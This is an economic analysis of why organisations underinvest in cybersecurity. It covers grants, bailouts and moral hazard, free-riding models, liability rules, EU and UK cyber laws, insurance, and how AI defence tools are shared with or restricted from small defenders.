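This kind of matching rule suits a defender that has money but ignores the benefit to others. The utility in the first example valued monitoring at 20, and monitoring cost 60. It would buy monitoring if its share were 30%, or 18, but not if its share were 40%, or 24. If it had only 10 to spend, even the 20% share, or 12, would be too much. The rule therefore tends to exclude the defenders with the least money unless a state helps. SC Media's *State and local governments request $300 million for cybersecurity grants* (2026) reports that the programme was generally popular but the matching requirement drew some criticism.

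Almost every state took part, though South Dakota did not apply in the first year. The money moved slowly. Congress's audit office found that by August 2024, nearly three years after the law passed, the government had provided $172 million to 33 states and territories. That money funded 839 projects, including security plans, new equipment and staff training, at an average of about $205,000 each. The auditors counted projects and asked officials for their views, so they could not establish how many breaches the grants had prevented.

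The programme's authority lapsed at the end of September 2025. The deal that ended that autumn's government shutdown revived it until 30 January 2026 but provided no money for new grants (StateTech, 2025). The House of Representatives passed a bill to continue the programme until 2033, but the Senate did not. In June 2026 state and local associations asked for $300 million for one year, compared with the programme's earlier average of $250 million a year. Congress had not renewed the programme by September (Quinlan, *Restoring State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program tops NASCIO's congressional priorities*, 2026). Officials from Florida, New York and Tennessee were still pressing for renewal in November, citing faster attacks that use AI (StateTech, *States to Congress*, 2026).

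The lapse offers a way to test why local governments relied on federal money. Those that could afford protection but preferred someone else to pay would probably have replaced the grants from their own budgets, while those that lacked the means would probably have stopped the projects. Nobody has yet published the spending data needed to tell which happened. Texas has set up its own cyber command with $135 million, so at least one large state was able and willing to pay. A county with a few thousand residents is much less able to do so, particularly now that the Multi-State sharing centre charges for membership.

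### Jaguar Land Rover and expected rescue

Britain's costliest cyberattack hit a private carmaker, Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), owned by India's Tata Motors. JLR shut down its systems at the start of September 2025 and stopped making cars for about five weeks, which left its suppliers with no orders to fill. The fall in car production took 0.17 percentage points off Britain's monthly economic output that September.

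The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that estimates the cost of major attacks, put the British economy's loss from the attack on Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) at £1.9 billion, within a range of £1.6 to £2.1 billion. It estimated that the attack affected more than 5,000 organisations. JLR would bear more than half of the cost, and suppliers, dealers and local businesses most of the rest, by the Centre's estimate. JLR's share was therefore much larger than that of the companies that NotPetya hit, which bore only about a fifth of the losses from that attack.

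At the end of September the British government agreed to guarantee a £1.5 billion commercial bank loan that JLR would repay over five years. Ministers wanted to protect JLR's 34,000 British jobs and another 120,000 in its supply chain. A guarantee is worth much less than a gift of the same size. If the guarantee cut JLR's interest rate by two percentage points, it would save the company at most £150 million over the five years, or 8% of the estimated loss.

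Even so, help after one attack may lead other firms to expect it after the next. Suppose an attack would cost a firm L, and protection costing c would reduce the yearly chance of an attack by d. If the firm expects the government to cover a share r of its loss, it buys protection only if

(1 − r)dL > c

With L = 1,000, d = 3 percentage points and c = 20, protection saves the firm 30 a year and costs 20, so the firm buys it. If the firm expects the government to cover 40% of the loss, protection saves it only 18, and it does not buy. The public then pays for part of a loss that the firm could have prevented at a reasonable price. If the firm expected the government to cover only 8%, it would still buy protection, because it would save 27.6.

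Economists call this moral hazard. It resembles free-riding because the firm relies on taxpayers' money, but that money pays for damage and does not protect the firm from attack. The firm would still suffer the breach, along with its suppliers and customers.

A government can announce that it will not help firms that are attacked, but they may not believe it, because once an attack has happened, refusing aid would put thousands of people out of work and could no longer prevent the breach. The economist James Buchanan called this kind of problem the Samaritan's dilemma. It is probably greatest for large employers and essential services. A small firm such as a print shop has little reason to expect a government rescue, so it has to bear its own losses or insure against them.

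There is no evidence that JLR neglected security because it expected help. The British government had never rescued a company in this way after a cyberattack. JLR reportedly had no cyber insurance, which suggests it may have underestimated the risk. The guarantee is more likely to affect what other companies do in future. JLR's suppliers could not have stopped the attack by protecting their own networks better, but the guarantee might weaken their motive to prepare for such disruptions by keeping cash in reserve or finding other customers.

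Public services can expect other kinds of help after an attack. When an attack disrupted the city of St. Paul in July 2025, Minnesota's governor sent the National Guard's cyber specialists. Such help reduces the city's losses, which slightly weakens its motive to prevent the next attack. But a small utility with no security staff would probably neglect its defences even if it expected no help, and withholding help would mainly hurt its customers.

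### Offers of help as AI-enabled attacks spread

On 27 August 2026 OpenAI and more than 100 other organisations warned that AI-enabled attacks would become much more widespread and sophisticated within months. Their open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, lists hospitals and water treatment plants among the services at risk. By early September more than 150 organisations had signed it, according to TechInformed.

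The letter's signatories want governments to pay for cyber defence, starting with essential services that lack staff or money. They want every organisation's leaders to make cyber defence an immediate priority. They also want AI companies to provide access to models, "significant funding", training and hands-on support. This reflects a fairly good understanding of the problem, since a model alone is of little use to a utility with one employee. But the letter contains no sums or deadlines, so signing it commits nobody to pay. None of the 128 signatories on one version of OpenAI's list was a hospital, a water utility or a local government, and many sell the security products or AI models that they want others to adopt.

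In August 2026 the National Rural Water Association and DEF CON Franklin, a volunteer project with roots in the hacker community, launched the Water Watch Center. It pays security firms to monitor utilities that serve fewer than 10,000 people, and the utilities get the service free. Cybersecurity Dive reports that five firms initially joined and agreed to share what they learn about attackers through the centre. Monitoring one utility can therefore help protect the others, a benefit that each utility would have had little reason to pay for itself.

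By late November the centre was helping utilities in 26 states (Geller 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help*), and more than 100 systems had contacted it (Teale 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help*). That is a small fraction of the roughly 45,000 that qualify, but the service was only three months old. The slow start may reflect limited awareness or staff time. It is hard to explain as free-riding, because a utility that ignores the offer gives up free protection for its own network.

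Others have proposed similar help on a larger scale. In testimony to Congress in May, Tisdale (2026) recommended funding the EPA to develop AI tools for small utilities and having travelling specialists help rural systems with security. In *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026), Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky called for stronger defences at large utilities and hands-on help for small ones. However, Hinchman noted that the federal budget request for 2027 would cut spending on infrastructure security assessments by about 42% from its 2026 level, and spending on outreach and technical assistance by about 65%.

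In *Who Pays?*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Surnow argues that small and foreign firms may suffer the heaviest losses if this help doesn't arrive. Criminals have tended to pursue rich companies, which can pay large ransoms, but Surnow reasons that large American companies can afford the best protection and are more likely to get access to the strongest AI models, as they did in Project Glasswing. Even with access, a small firm may be unable to pay for the computing or for people to act on the results.

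Surnow's conclusion is a forecast, based on who has money and access rather than on a count of victims. Anthropic's wider access programme has already made part of it less certain, though the point about staff still stands. Surnow suggests that AI companies or trusted third parties scan small customers' networks, so that the customers don't have to run the model themselves. The customers would still have to fix whatever the scans found.

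If large companies become harder to attack, some criminals may switch to smaller targets. A rural hospital would then need more protection because others had bought more security, whereas a free-rider would need less.

Free-riding is more plausible among those who could pay for the hospital's protection. Suppose the state, the federal government and an AI company each value a safer rural hospital at 30, and protecting it costs 50. Protection is worth 90 to them together, but none will pay 50 alone, and each would prefer that the other two pay. If the cost fell to 25, each would be willing to pay alone but might still wait for another to do it. States have asked Congress to pay, while the open letter's signatories have called on governments and one another. Part of this may be honest disagreement about whose job it is. The hospital remains unprotected while they wait, even if it would accept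 the help.

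## Subsidies, standards, liability and shared access to AI tools

A remedy has to address the reason protection is low. The state, the federal government and the AI company could protect the rural hospital by agreeing to split the cost, or a law could make one of them responsible for its security. Neither would help much at a water utility whose only employee has no time to run a monitoring tool.

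| Why protection is too low | Remedy that fits | Remedy likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Free-riding on a shared input, such as an audit of common software | Common funding, or one provider with a duty to supply it | A small public contribution, which lets the current payer cut back |
| Coordination failure | A minimum standard that all expect the others to meet | A grant to one defender, whose extra effort is wasted |
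| Harm to others that the defender ignores | A fine, liability or a standard of care | Advice about the defender's own risk |
| Lack of money or staff | A grant, or a service that someone else runs | A fine, which takes money the defender needs for protection |

### Paying for a shared input

In the total-effort example, each of five defenders stood to lose 10 if the system failed, and effort cost 1 per unit. One of them supplied 2.30 units, although 3.91 would have been best for the group. If the government supplies one unit free, that defender still wants a total of 2.30, so it cuts its own effort to 1.30 and security does not improve. In the version where each further unit costs more than the last and all five contribute, they cut their combined effort by 0.71 units, so the free unit adds only 0.29. Public money for shared code therefore improves security most when it pays for work that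 nobody was doing.

The government could avoid this by supplying all 3.91 units itself. It could instead pay 80% of the cost of each unit. The defender would then face a price of 0.2 and buy ln(10/0.2) = 3.91 units, and the subsidy would cost the government 3.13.

A compulsory levy would need no government money. If the five defenders split the cost of 3.91 units equally, each pays 0.78 and has a net gain of 9.02. The defender that used to pay for everything rises from 6.70 to 9.02. The other four already had 9.00 while they were free-riding, so they gain only 0.02 each. It may be hard to win their votes for the levy, even though it makes nobody worse off.

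### Fines and the duty of care

*System Reliability and Free Riding* works out which legal rules would lead defenders to protect themselves as much as the group needs. Take the earlier pair of a hospital, with v₁ = 10 and c₁ = 1, and a bank, with v₂ = 30 and c₂ = 2. Under total effort the bank supplied 2.71 units, although the hospital could have done the work for half the price. Suppose the hospital must pay a fine equal to the bank's loss, v₂, whenever the system fails. It then receives

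v₁P(F) − v₂[1 − P(F)] − c₁x₁

and adds effort until

(v₁ + v₂)P′(F) = c₁

This is the condition for the social optimum. With P(F) = 1 − exp(−F), the hospital supplies ln 40 = 3.69 units, the bank stops contributing, and the failure rate falls from 6.7% to 2.5%. The paper prints the fine with a plus sign, as if the hospital received the money, but the condition it then states is correct. A hospital that received 30 after every failure would spend nothing on protection.

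*System Reliability and Free Riding* concludes that the fine should fall on whoever can reduce the risk most cheaply. This is efficient but may seem unfair. The fine cuts the hospital's net gain from 9.33, when it was free-riding, to 5.31, while the bank gains 6.67. If the fine were paid to the bank as compensation, the bank would be equally well off whether or not the system failed. It would then spend nothing, which is right here because the hospital should do all the work. But if compensation exceeded its losses, the bank would want the system to fail.

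Under the weakest-link rule, the same compensation would again lead the bank to spend nothing, which would let the intruder in however much the hospital spent. A fine paid to the government would avoid that problem, but it would not lead to a single level of protection. The hospital would match the bank's effort up to 3.69 units, and the bank would match the hospital's up to 2.71, so any common effort from 0 to 2.71 would be an equilibrium. The optimum is ln(40/3) = 2.59 units each.

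A negligence rule solves this. The court sets a standard of due care, here 2.59 units. A defender that meets it owes nothing after a breach, and one that falls short must pay the other's losses. Suppose the bank meets the standard and the hospital is considering a lower effort, x. Another unit would bring the hospital

(v₁ + v₂)P′(x) − c₁

At the optimum, (v₁ + v₂)P′ equals c₁ + c₂, and below the optimum it is larger. Each additional unit therefore gains the hospital more than c₂, so it keeps adding effort until it reaches the standard. It stops there because extra effort is wasted when the bank does not match it. The same argument applies to the bank.

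The standard also helps defenders coordinate. According to the paper, other equilibria remain, but the standard may give defenders a common target. In this example, it could also give the hospital a reason to take due care even if the bank did nothing. A breach would then be certain, and the hospital would rather spend 2.59 on due care than owe the bank 30. But the hospital could argue that the bank's own neglect would have let the intruder in anyway. If the court agreed, the hospital would have no reason to act alone, and the standard would help only if each expected the other to follow it.

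A standard can also drive out the defenders with the least at stake. In the group of five whose print shop had a stake of only 2, the optimum was 2.13 units each. A standard set at that level would leave the print shop with a net loss of 0.37, so it would do better to disconnect if it could. The others would have to help pay for its protection to keep it connected.

Fines and damages have little effect on a hospital that a serious breach would bankrupt anyway. Inspecting its defences before a breach may work better, if the hospital can afford to fix what the inspector finds.

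### Laws in force and pending

European and British legislators have mostly chosen standards, backed by duties to report and by fines.

| Law | Who must act | Main duties | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of connected hardware and software | Build secure products, handle flaws, report those that attackers exploit | Reporting duties in force since 11 September 2026, most others from 11 December 2027 |
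| EU NIS2 Directive | Mainly medium and large organisations in 18 sectors | Manage security risks, report serious incidents | National laws were due by 17 October 2024, a deadline most member states missed |
| British Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Essential services, data centres, larger IT providers and critical suppliers | Manage security risks, report serious incidents, warn affected customers | Still before Parliament |

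The Cyber Resilience Act makes the manufacturer responsible for an input that many defenders share. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, a manufacturer must send a warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Skadden's *Get Ready* (2026) suggests that these duties may also push companies to fix such flaws and tell customers about them.

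According to Jones Day (2026), the reporting duties include products sold before the main rules apply. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, notes that the reporting duties continue after a manufacturer stops supporting a product, but the duty to handle flaws ends. A water utility with old pump controllers may therefore learn that attackers are using a flaw that the manufacturer need not fix. Manufacturers also don't have to search their old products for flaws. The reporting duty begins when they become aware of an attack, so they have little reason to look for one, although a customer's complaint or a press report can also trigger the duty.

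From December 2027, the Act will also require a manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component, including an open-source one, to tell whoever maintains it. If the manufacturer has written a fix, it must share that too. This rule targets free-riding by companies that repair their own copy of shared code and keep the fix to themselves. It does not require the company to pay a volunteer to review the fix.

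NIS2 and the British Bill regulate the organisations that run the systems. Taylor Wessing (2025) describes the Bill's changes to existing British rules as largely in line with NIS2. The government introduced the Bill on 12 November 2025, and the Commons passed it on 16 June 2026 (UK Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*). The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords are due to take up the Bill again on 7 December (Business Quarter, *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges*, 2026).

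In its impact assessment, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), Britain's technology department, DSIT, bases the economic case for the Bill on five market failures: spillovers, public goods, coordination failure, suppliers that know more about their security than their customers do, and businesses that do not know their own risks. It finds all five in each of the four groups that the Bill would newly regulate. That may be true, but finding every failure in every group gives little guidance on which remedy to use. The list omits lack of means, which a legal duty does not correct.

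DSIT also argues that voluntary guidance has failed. In a 2025 survey, 72% of businesses called security a high priority, but only 49% had done anything in the past year to identify their risks. Just 12% had heard of the government's main guidance or its Cyber Essentials scheme, which certifies five basic protections. These figures are better evidence that businesses don't know what to do than that they are unwilling to do it. A certificate could still help defenders coordinate, because it lets the bank check that the hospital has done its part.

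The strongest part of the Bill may be its treatment of managed service providers, the companies that run other organisations' IT. An intruder who breaks into one can reach hundreds or thousands of its customers. A standard for the provider protects even a print shop that has never heard of Cyber Essentials and has nobody to install patches. But the Bill covers only medium and large providers, so a print shop that uses a small local firm would not benefit. The Bill would also let regulators designate critical suppliers, including small ones. The UK government's *Summary of the Bill* cites a 2024 attack on a company that ran blood tests for the National Health Service. The attack led hospitals to postpone more than 11,000 appointments and procedures and contributed to a patient's death.

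Organisations would have to report serious incidents within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72. At present they report only incidents that have already disrupted services significantly, and regulators received just 13, 12 and 22 reports in 2019, 2020 and 2021. IT providers and data centres would also have to warn customers who had probably been affected by an attack. A warning lets customers limit losses they could not have prevented, provided they do not mistake it for a scam.

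The maximum fine would rise from £17 million to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For less serious breaches, it would be £10 million or 2%. According to the UK government's *Enforcement* (2025), complying can cost a large company more than the present maximum. Suppose a company with a turnover of £2 billion would have to spend £20 million to comply. Its maximum fine would rise to £80 million. But if it thought it had only a one in five chance of paying that, its expected loss would be £16 million, which is less than the cost of complying, so it might still not comply.

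These fines also differ from the one in *System Reliability and Free Riding* because they depend on turnover, not on the harm to others. An IT provider with a turnover of £50 million could be fined at most £17 million, even if its carelessness cost its customers £100 million. However, a regulator can act before anyone suffers a breach, and must consider what the organisation did to put things right.

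The government estimates that the Bill will cost less than £150 million a year, and that cyberattacks cost British businesses £14.7 billion a year. The Bill would need to prevent only about 1% of those losses to pay for itself, but it covers just a small share of the businesses that suffer them.

The new duties will take time to come into force because most need further regulations after the Bill becomes law, and the government has promised to consult on those regulations and allow time to adjust. The regulations will also have to deal with AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes an amendment of 19 October 2026 meant to help the government learn how AI-related security incidents occur and prevent more of them.

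### Insurance

An insurer could enforce a standard without a law by refusing cover to careless firms or charging them more. Suppose an attack would cost a firm 1,000, and protection costing 20 a year would cut the yearly chance of an attack from 6% to 3%. An uninsured firm would buy the protection because it reduces expected losses by 30 a year. A fully insured firm has no reason to buy it if its premium does not depend on its defences. The insurer can restore the incentive by taking 30 off the yearly premium for protected firms.

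But the discount reflects only the losses that the insurer covers. If an attack would also cost the firm's customers 1,000 that they could not recover from the firm, a safeguard with the same effect would be worth 60 in total. The firm would still save only 30, so it would turn down a safeguard that cost 40. Insurance can correct a firm's neglect of its own risks, but it does not make the firm pay for harm to others unless the law already does.

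Insurers now commonly ask applicants whether they use two-factor authentication and keep backups. The effect on security is hard to measure, because an insurer that accepts only well-protected firms will have well-protected customers even if its requirements change nobody's behaviour. Researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, concluded in 2021 that insurance was doing less to improve security than policymakers and businesses might hope. Insurers have tightened their conditions since then, so that conclusion may be out of date.

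### A model of unequal access to AI tools

In *Strategic commitments shape collective cybersecurity under AI inequality*, Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues (2026) ask whether helping a few defenders could improve protection for all. In their model, attackers choose whether to attack, and defenders choose between a strong, expensive AI defence and a weak, cheap one. Attackers and defenders occasionally compare results with another member of their own group and tend to copy whoever is doing better, rather than calculating the best choice.

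The table gives the payoffs in the main example.

| | Strong defence (costs 0.41) | Weak defence (costs 0.20) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of stopping an attack | 82% | 75% |
| Defender's payoff under attack | 0.165 | 0.188 |
| Defender's payoff without attacks | 0.340 | 0.350 |
| Attacker's payoff from attacking | −0.508 | 0.300 |

Each defender gets a slightly higher payoff from the weak defence, whether or not attackers are active. But attacks are profitable only against weak defences. If all defenders chose the strong defence, attackers would give up and each defender's payoff would be 0.340, compared with 0.188 when all choose the weak one and attacks continue. Each defender ignores its own contribution to deterring attackers. This is not free-riding in the strict sense, because no defender would choose the strong defence even if all the others chose the weak one.

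Bashir and colleagues then add committed defenders, who always use the strong defence whatever it costs and set an example for others. These might be government agencies or regulated companies. In a further version, a subsidy covers the committed defenders' whole cost. The next table gives averages over 10,000 sets of randomly chosen payoffs, with 100 defenders in each.

| Committed defenders | Share using strong defence | Rate of attempted attacks | Rate of successful attacks |
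|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 39.3% | 13.4% |
| 6 | 81% | 37.5% | 10.8% |
| 6, with subsidy | nearly 100% | 36.0% | 8.8% |
| All 100 | 100% | 36.2% | 9.1% |

Six subsidised defenders appear to achieve as much as a hundred committed ones, and successful attacks fall by about a third. Most of the fall comes from defenders blocking attacks, since attackers try almost as often as before.

The subsidy's effect depends on the doubtful assumption that defenders count other defenders' subsidies when they decide whether to copy the strong defence. In the main example, a defender under attack does 0.022 worse with the strong defence. The model averages the subsidies over all 100 defenders and adds the result to the payoff that others see for the strong defence. Six subsidies of 0.41 add 0.025, which makes the strong defence look better, while five add only 0.021. Bashir and colleagues therefore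 find that the secure outcome takes over at six. But the defenders who copy the strong defence receive no subsidy, so they still pay 0.41 and do worse. A hospital might imitate a successful neighbour for a while, but it would probably notice that it was paying the full cost itself.

The reported benefit to defenders has a similar weakness, because it disappears once the cost of the subsidy is counted, although attackers still do badly. With ten committed defenders, the subsidy raises the average defender's payoff from 0.274 to 0.315. That gain of 0.041 equals the subsidy's cost per defender (ten payments of 0.41 shared among 100), and the model leaves out whoever pays it.

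The random trials also include only cases in which a strong defence makes attacking less attractive, so they cannot show how often this happens. Bashir and colleagues acknowledge that the attackers in their model are all alike and never adapt. They conclude that supporting defenders works better than penalising attackers, but they do not compare the costs of the two. In their simpler model without committed defenders, attacks stop entirely when attacking becomes expensive enough.

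Setting an example may still be useful where defenders do not know whether a tool works. A utility that sees a similar utility use AI monitoring successfully gets evidence that a vendor cannot provide. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues, 2026) finds that secure behaviour spreads more easily when defenders interact with and copy only their neighbours, because groups of protected neighbours support one another. Helping several utilities in one region might therefore do more than giving the same help to utilities scattered across a country. However, the result comes from a model in which players on a grid both attack and defend, which does not describe water utilities well.

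### How AI tools reach small defenders

AI companies give some defenders more access to their strongest models than they give the public, an approach that researchers call differential access. Project Glasswing is the largest example. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme checks users' identities before it relaxes the limits on security work. Bashir and colleagues cite another OpenAI arrangement, which gave US federal agencies ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency for a year. This removed price as an obstacle, but the agencies it helped include some of the country's largest organisations.

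Vetting favours large organisations even if nobody intends it to. Suppose it costs an AI company $500 to check an applicant. The company can easily recover that from a bank that will spend $1 million a year on the model, but not from a print shop that will spend $200. It could instead vet one managed service provider and let it use the model to protect 500 print shops. Vetting would then cost $1 per shop, and the shops would not need their own staff who could use the model.

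Besides donated credits, defenders can use free open-source tools. DARPA, the US defence research agency, held a two-year contest called the AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams built systems to find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. In the August 2025 final, the systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws. The teams agreed to release their systems for anyone to use. At that price, money is no longer much of an obstacle to searching a small project's code, but someone still has to set up the system and review its repairs.

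Small defenders have the least to do when protection is built into their cloud services. An email provider that uses AI to block false payment requests protects the school and the print shop without either having to choose a tool. The provider also learns from attacks on all its customers, so it does not have to persuade them to share what they know. But as with automatic updates, one company's mistake can affect every customer at once, and the utility's pump controllers get little help.

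### Wide or restricted release

An AI company that releases a powerful model to everyone also gives it to attackers. If it restricts the model to selected defenders, other defenders go without. The better choice depends on how many defenders would use the model and how long attackers would have to wait for a similar one.

Suppose there are 1,000 organisations, each with a 10% chance of a breach this year. A new AI model would cut that to 4% for those that use it, as long as attackers don't have it. If attackers do have it, the chance would be 8% for users and 20% for the rest.

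| Who has the model | Expected breaches |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 |
| 100 vetted defenders, no attackers | 94 |
| 100 vetted defenders and attackers | 188 |
| Everyone, and half the defenders use it | 140 |
| Everyone, and all the defenders use it | 80 |

Restricted release is better here unless more than 88% of defenders would use the model. Few tools are adopted that widely, and the organisations with the fewest staff would probably be the last to adopt it. But restriction becomes worse than wide release once attackers steal the model or get an equally good one from a competitor. Restriction therefore helps only until then, and how much it helps depends on what the vetted defenders do in that time.

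If they use the model only on their own networks, outsiders gain nothing from the delay. If they are software makers who use it to find and fix flaws, outsiders benefit whenever they install an update. If these fixes cut each of the 900 outsiders' chance of a breach from 10% to 7%, the expected total would be 67 breaches, fewer than in any row of the table. This favours restricting tools that find flaws and write exploits while sharing the fixes widely. The case for restricting tools that sort alerts or install updates is much weaker, since an attacker can do less with them.

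### The case for leaving it to the market

An optimist could argue that these remedies won't be needed for long. AI tools are getting cheaper, vendors are competing to put them into ordinary products, and a defender that can buy good protection for very little has no reason to wait for someone else to buy it.

The total-effort model gives this argument some support. If the cost of effort in the group of five falls from 1 to 0.2 per unit, equilibrium effort rises from 2.30 units to 3.91 and the failure rate falls from 10% to 2%. The optimum also rises, to 5.52 units, so the defenders still free-ride, but the net gain the group loses through free-riding falls from 2.39 to 0.48.

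Lower prices also help defenders that lack money. The utility that had only 20 to spend could not afford monitoring at 60 but could at 20. However, if the 60 consisted of 20 for software and 40 for someone to act on the alerts, the utility could not afford monitoring even if the software were free. Competition will therefore help small defenders most if vendors sell a service that includes acting on alerts, not just the software.

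Two things could undermine the optimists' case. First, AI also makes attacks cheaper, which in the contest models can cancel out the gain from cheaper defence. Second, customers find it hard to judge how secure a product is. Suppose a more secure product costs 10 more to make and is worth 30 more to a hospital. If the hospital can't tell it from an inferior one, a vendor that leaves out the extra security can undercut an honest competitor, and more competition increases the pressure to do so. The Cyber Resilience Act's product security rules are meant to prevent this, but they will not apply until December 2027.
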